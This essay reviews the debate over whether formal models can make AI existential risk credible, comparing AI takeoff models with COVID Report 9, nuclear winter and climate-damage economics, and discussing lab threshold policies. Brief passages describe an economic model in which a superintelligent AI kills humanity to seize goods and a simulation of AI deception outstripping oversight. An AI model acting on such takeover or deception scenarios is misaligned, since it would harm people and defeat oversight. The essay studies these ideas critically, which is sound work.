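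The modellers defend their approach with the example of oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies and public agencies had argued for decades about how to decommission them. By the modellers' account, once a model had focused the discussion on specific assumptions, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California made it law. This is encouraging, but people could study the platforms because they already existed, unlike the future AI systems that takeoff models describe.

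*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* responds to Cowen with a model from his own field, a textbook economy in which consumers trade goods at prices that balance supply and demand. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. The paper proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and that no other equilibrium makes it better off.

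The result depends on an attack that always succeeds at no loss to the AI. Suppose instead that a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing, while trade would give it 40 of the 100 available units of goods. If it wants as many goods as possible, it should attack only if the chance of success is above 40%. If killing everyone also halved the supply, because people had been producing the goods, the chance would have to be above 80%. The original article explicitly leaves open whether AI could kill everyone. The model identifies the chance of success as the quantity people should argue about, but doesn't estimate it.

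Someone else sent Cowen a simulation in which AI becomes better aligned at first, then much worse once its skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. Its builder reported that Cowen thought it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, since the deception and the oversight were both assumptions.

### Whether there is anything to model with

One commenter on *Where's the foom?* argued that a formal risk estimate has to be based on a science, as LA-602 was based on physics, and that no general science of intelligence exists. The candidate theories are too general for calculating a risk. An AI that rewrote itself might also abandon the design researchers had analysed, and there is no science for calculating the chance that a laboratory will leak its model.

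The post's author replied that the physicists at Los Alamos had no complete science of society either, and needed to model only one core step. This is partly right, since the growth equations do model one step, from better AI to faster research. But the physicists knew what to calculate to find out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody has found a comparable calculation for whether people would lose control of AI.

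Another reply is a thought experiment in which someone ten million years ago has to prove, with a model tested against data, that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten those of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. No trend would have pointed to the danger, because it depended on inventions such as weapons. The example shows that a real danger can exist without a model, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish that danger from the many imagined ones that never arrived.

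### Uncertainty and safety

Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* responds to another post by Cowen, in which he argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. Cowen called extinction a distant possibility, like every other imagined future, and concluded that society should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander criticised him for reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

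Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and didn't find one. The base rate of extinction could be low, because past inventions haven't killed everyone, or very high, because more intelligent successors repeatedly replaced earlier human species. Counting extinction as one of a hundred possible futures doesn't make it unlikely, since anyone can shrink its share by dividing the good futures more finely. A lack of proof doesn't reduce a danger to zero either. Alexander recalls that in early 2020 doctors dismissed person-to-person spread of the new coronavirus because no study had shown it.

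Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but his rule of giving 50% to any statement you know nothing about doesn't work. Applied separately to "AI kills everyone with a disease", "AI kills everyone in some other way" and "AI doesn't kill everyone", it gives a total of 150%, when the probabilities should add up to 100%. He reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about the question for a long time, a process Cowen found hard to assess.

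The charge applies more to Cowen's advice to go ahead with AI than to his request for a model. A person can ask for better evidence of danger without assuming there is no danger. But going ahead is also a policy, and Cowen had no model showing it was safe.

### How much the newer models supply

In 2023 one of the people discussing Cowen's challenge offered $300 for an explicit model of when self-improvement becomes runaway. Their example of self-improvement that doesn't was a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. A compiler can produce a faster version of itself, and then a slightly faster one, but the gains soon run out. As a simple check, the model also couldn't imply that a self-improving AI would have taken over in 1982.

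The models of 2025 and 2026 do much to make the risk believable. They specify the condition for acceleration, and researchers have begun to estimate the parameters from data. This meets Cowen's request to see the assumptions, but much of the research is in working papers and online reports, and its predictions have been tested little.

None of this modeling derives a catastrophe. Cowen asked for a model of how the world is supposed to end, and he still doesn't have a tested one. He may not need much persuading about the pace of AI. According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, he signed a statement, along with Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

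### COVID and Report 9

Cowen's comparison assumes that formal models make a risk credible because people can test them, but the most influential COVID model changed policy before anyone outside the team could test it properly. The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, on 16 March 2020. It predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 in Great Britain if measures slowed the epidemic without stopping it. According to *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*, the predicted range with the strongest measures was 5,600 to 48,000 deaths, with a best estimate of 20,000.

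The UK government introduced advisory restrictions the same day and a compulsory lockdown a week later. The report's web page says the modelling informed policy in Britain and elsewhere, and *The coronavirus response* likewise finds that Imperial's models informed much of British policy. Ministers could also see Italy's hospitals filling up, so nobody can say exactly how much the report changed their decisions.

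The 510,000 figure can't be checked, because Britain did act. The UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID by the end of 2023, according to The Week's *UK's COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025). Although that total is close to 250,000, it doesn't confirm the forecast, because it reflects several years, lockdowns and vaccines. The best estimate for the strongest measures was much too low. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports 45,130 deaths in England alone by 1 June 2020. Britain may have locked down later than the estimate assumed, which would explain part of the difference.

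Outsiders couldn't at first examine the program behind Report 9. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* criticizes the report for not publishing its algorithm and for drawing its assumptions from a preprint by an overlapping team. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released files that reproduce the report's tables, with a certificate from an outside check. This showed that the calculation was repeatable, but not that it was accurate.

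The models still cause arguments. In November 2025 the UK's COVID inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave (Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*). Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, traces the figure, a 48% reduction, to the Imperial team, and reports critics complaining that the inquiry had presented speculation as fact. The separate model of lockdown timing had estimated a 74% reduction. Connah (2026), replying for the inquiry, accepted that the word "established" in its summary was "too definitive". Many more people read summaries than full reports, but the inquiry had used the more cautious "estimated" and "could have" in its full report.

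### Nuclear winter

The nuclear winter study is close to what Cowen asked for. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a refereed paper in *Science* about the smoke and dust that a nuclear war would put into the air. For wars of several thousand megatons, they calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even a 100-megaton attack on cities might cause months of frost. They didn't estimate the chance of a war, so their forecast was conditional, like those of the takeoff models.

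They had modelled a single column of air, without winds or an ocean to bring warmth to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling, and judged the most apocalyptic version very unlikely. By 1990 the original five had revised their estimate to average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C in northern mid-latitudes, which would still ruin harvests. Later climate models have again shown severe cooling that lasts for years, although researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause it.

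The first nuclear winter temperature estimates were too extreme, even though they had been peer reviewed. The advantage of a formal model was that critics could identify the missing winds and oceans, add them and recalculate. Its political effect is harder to establish. Mikhail Gorbachev later said such models had been a great stimulus to act, but he was speaking in hindsight, and the arms treaties of the 1980s had many other causes.

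### The economics of climate damage

Cowen's climate example combines two kinds of model with very different records. Forecasts of warming have mostly been accurate since the 1970s. Economists add equations for how much that warming would cost, and the results have shaped American regulation through the "social cost of carbon", the dollar value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 the US government used three such models to reach a central figure of $21. Changing only the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today, moved it between $5 and $35. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency's central figure was $190.

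The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that these models were close to useless for policy. In his view, the formulas for damage had no basis in theory or data, the models gave no information about catastrophe, and their precision was an illusion. For example, William Nordhaus's standard damage formula and Martin Weitzman's alternative both put the loss from 2 °C of warming at about 1% of economic output, but at 6 °C Nordhaus's gives about 8% and Weitzman's gives 50%. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6 °C, so the data can't show which is right, just as METR's early data couldn't distinguish between titotal's curves.

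Pindyck supported a carbon tax and thought the possibility of a catastrophe was the main reason for strict climate policy. He proposed assessing that possibility through rough judgements of plausible outcomes and their probabilities, which is much like asking experts for p(doom). He preferred an openly subjective number to one that looked as if it came from a tested model.

### Whether AI 2027 needed referees

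By June 2025 the field had a widely read formal model, *AI 2027*, and the debate turned to who should check it. Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) praised titotal's critique of the model, and Cowen thought the episode vindicated his call for traditional peer review and formal modelling.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* calls this absurd, because the critique was itself peer review. According to titotal, Eli Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and promised several changes. The article calls traditional review completely broken. Journals would certainly struggle to keep up, since new AI models had already added to METR's data by the time the critique appeared.

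Journals have the advantage that reviewers check a paper before publication and an independent editor decides whether the changes are good enough. titotal had been happy to ignore *AI 2027* until it kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views. Such public review depends on popularity, and most of the audience will never see the corrections. Researchers can have both kinds of review, since a journal paper can still attract public criticism after publication.

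Good referees would probably have questioned the curve with the built-in end date, because it is visible in the equations. They might well have missed the coding error, since referees seldom run the code. A certificate like Report 9's would presumably have missed it too, because a faulty program can produce the same results every time it runs. Paying a few critics to examine the model before the launch would have been faster than journal review and more reliable than waiting for the video to spread.

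titotal's practical advice was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* replies that most people are underreacting to AI, so those who change their plans because of *AI 2027* may be acting more robustly than everyone else. That is true only if the risk is substantial, which is what the model was supposed to help establish.

### Thresholds for action

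A company can avoid some of this argument by deciding in advance what it will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. One way to cross the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a lower trigger for stronger protections, two years of average past progress in one year.

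Neither rule needs a probability of doom, but both need a good measurement. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling, but its confidence interval extended well above and below two. METR used a different scale from the 2024 policy, but the same difficulty would arise on any scale. A company required to act once a doubling was plausible would already have to act, while one allowed to wait until a doubling was nearly certain would not. The rule has to specify which standard applies and who does the measuring. Much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues requested would help.

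Waiting for proof is also risky when progress is fast. A company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make as much progress during a three-month wait for confirmation as it would have made in fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

Ord proposes that laboratories report their generation times, which would give an earlier and simpler signal. He is most interested in the time for pre-training, in which a new model learns from a large body of data, and the time for the later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Doubling times can't replace these figures because they combine the length of a round with the size of the improvement. A six-month round that quadruples capability has the same three-month doubling time as a three-month round that doubles it, but the six-month round gives outsiders twice as long to examine each system.

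Company records show when a training run began and ended, so an auditor could check how long each generation of AI took to train without a staff survey or an agreed scale of intelligence. Reporting would be harder for an AI that constantly revises the software around a model, because it may have no distinct generations. For full training runs, though, a company could promise to slow down before new systems start arriving faster than testers can evaluate them. Testers can find out how long they need by timing their work on today's models.
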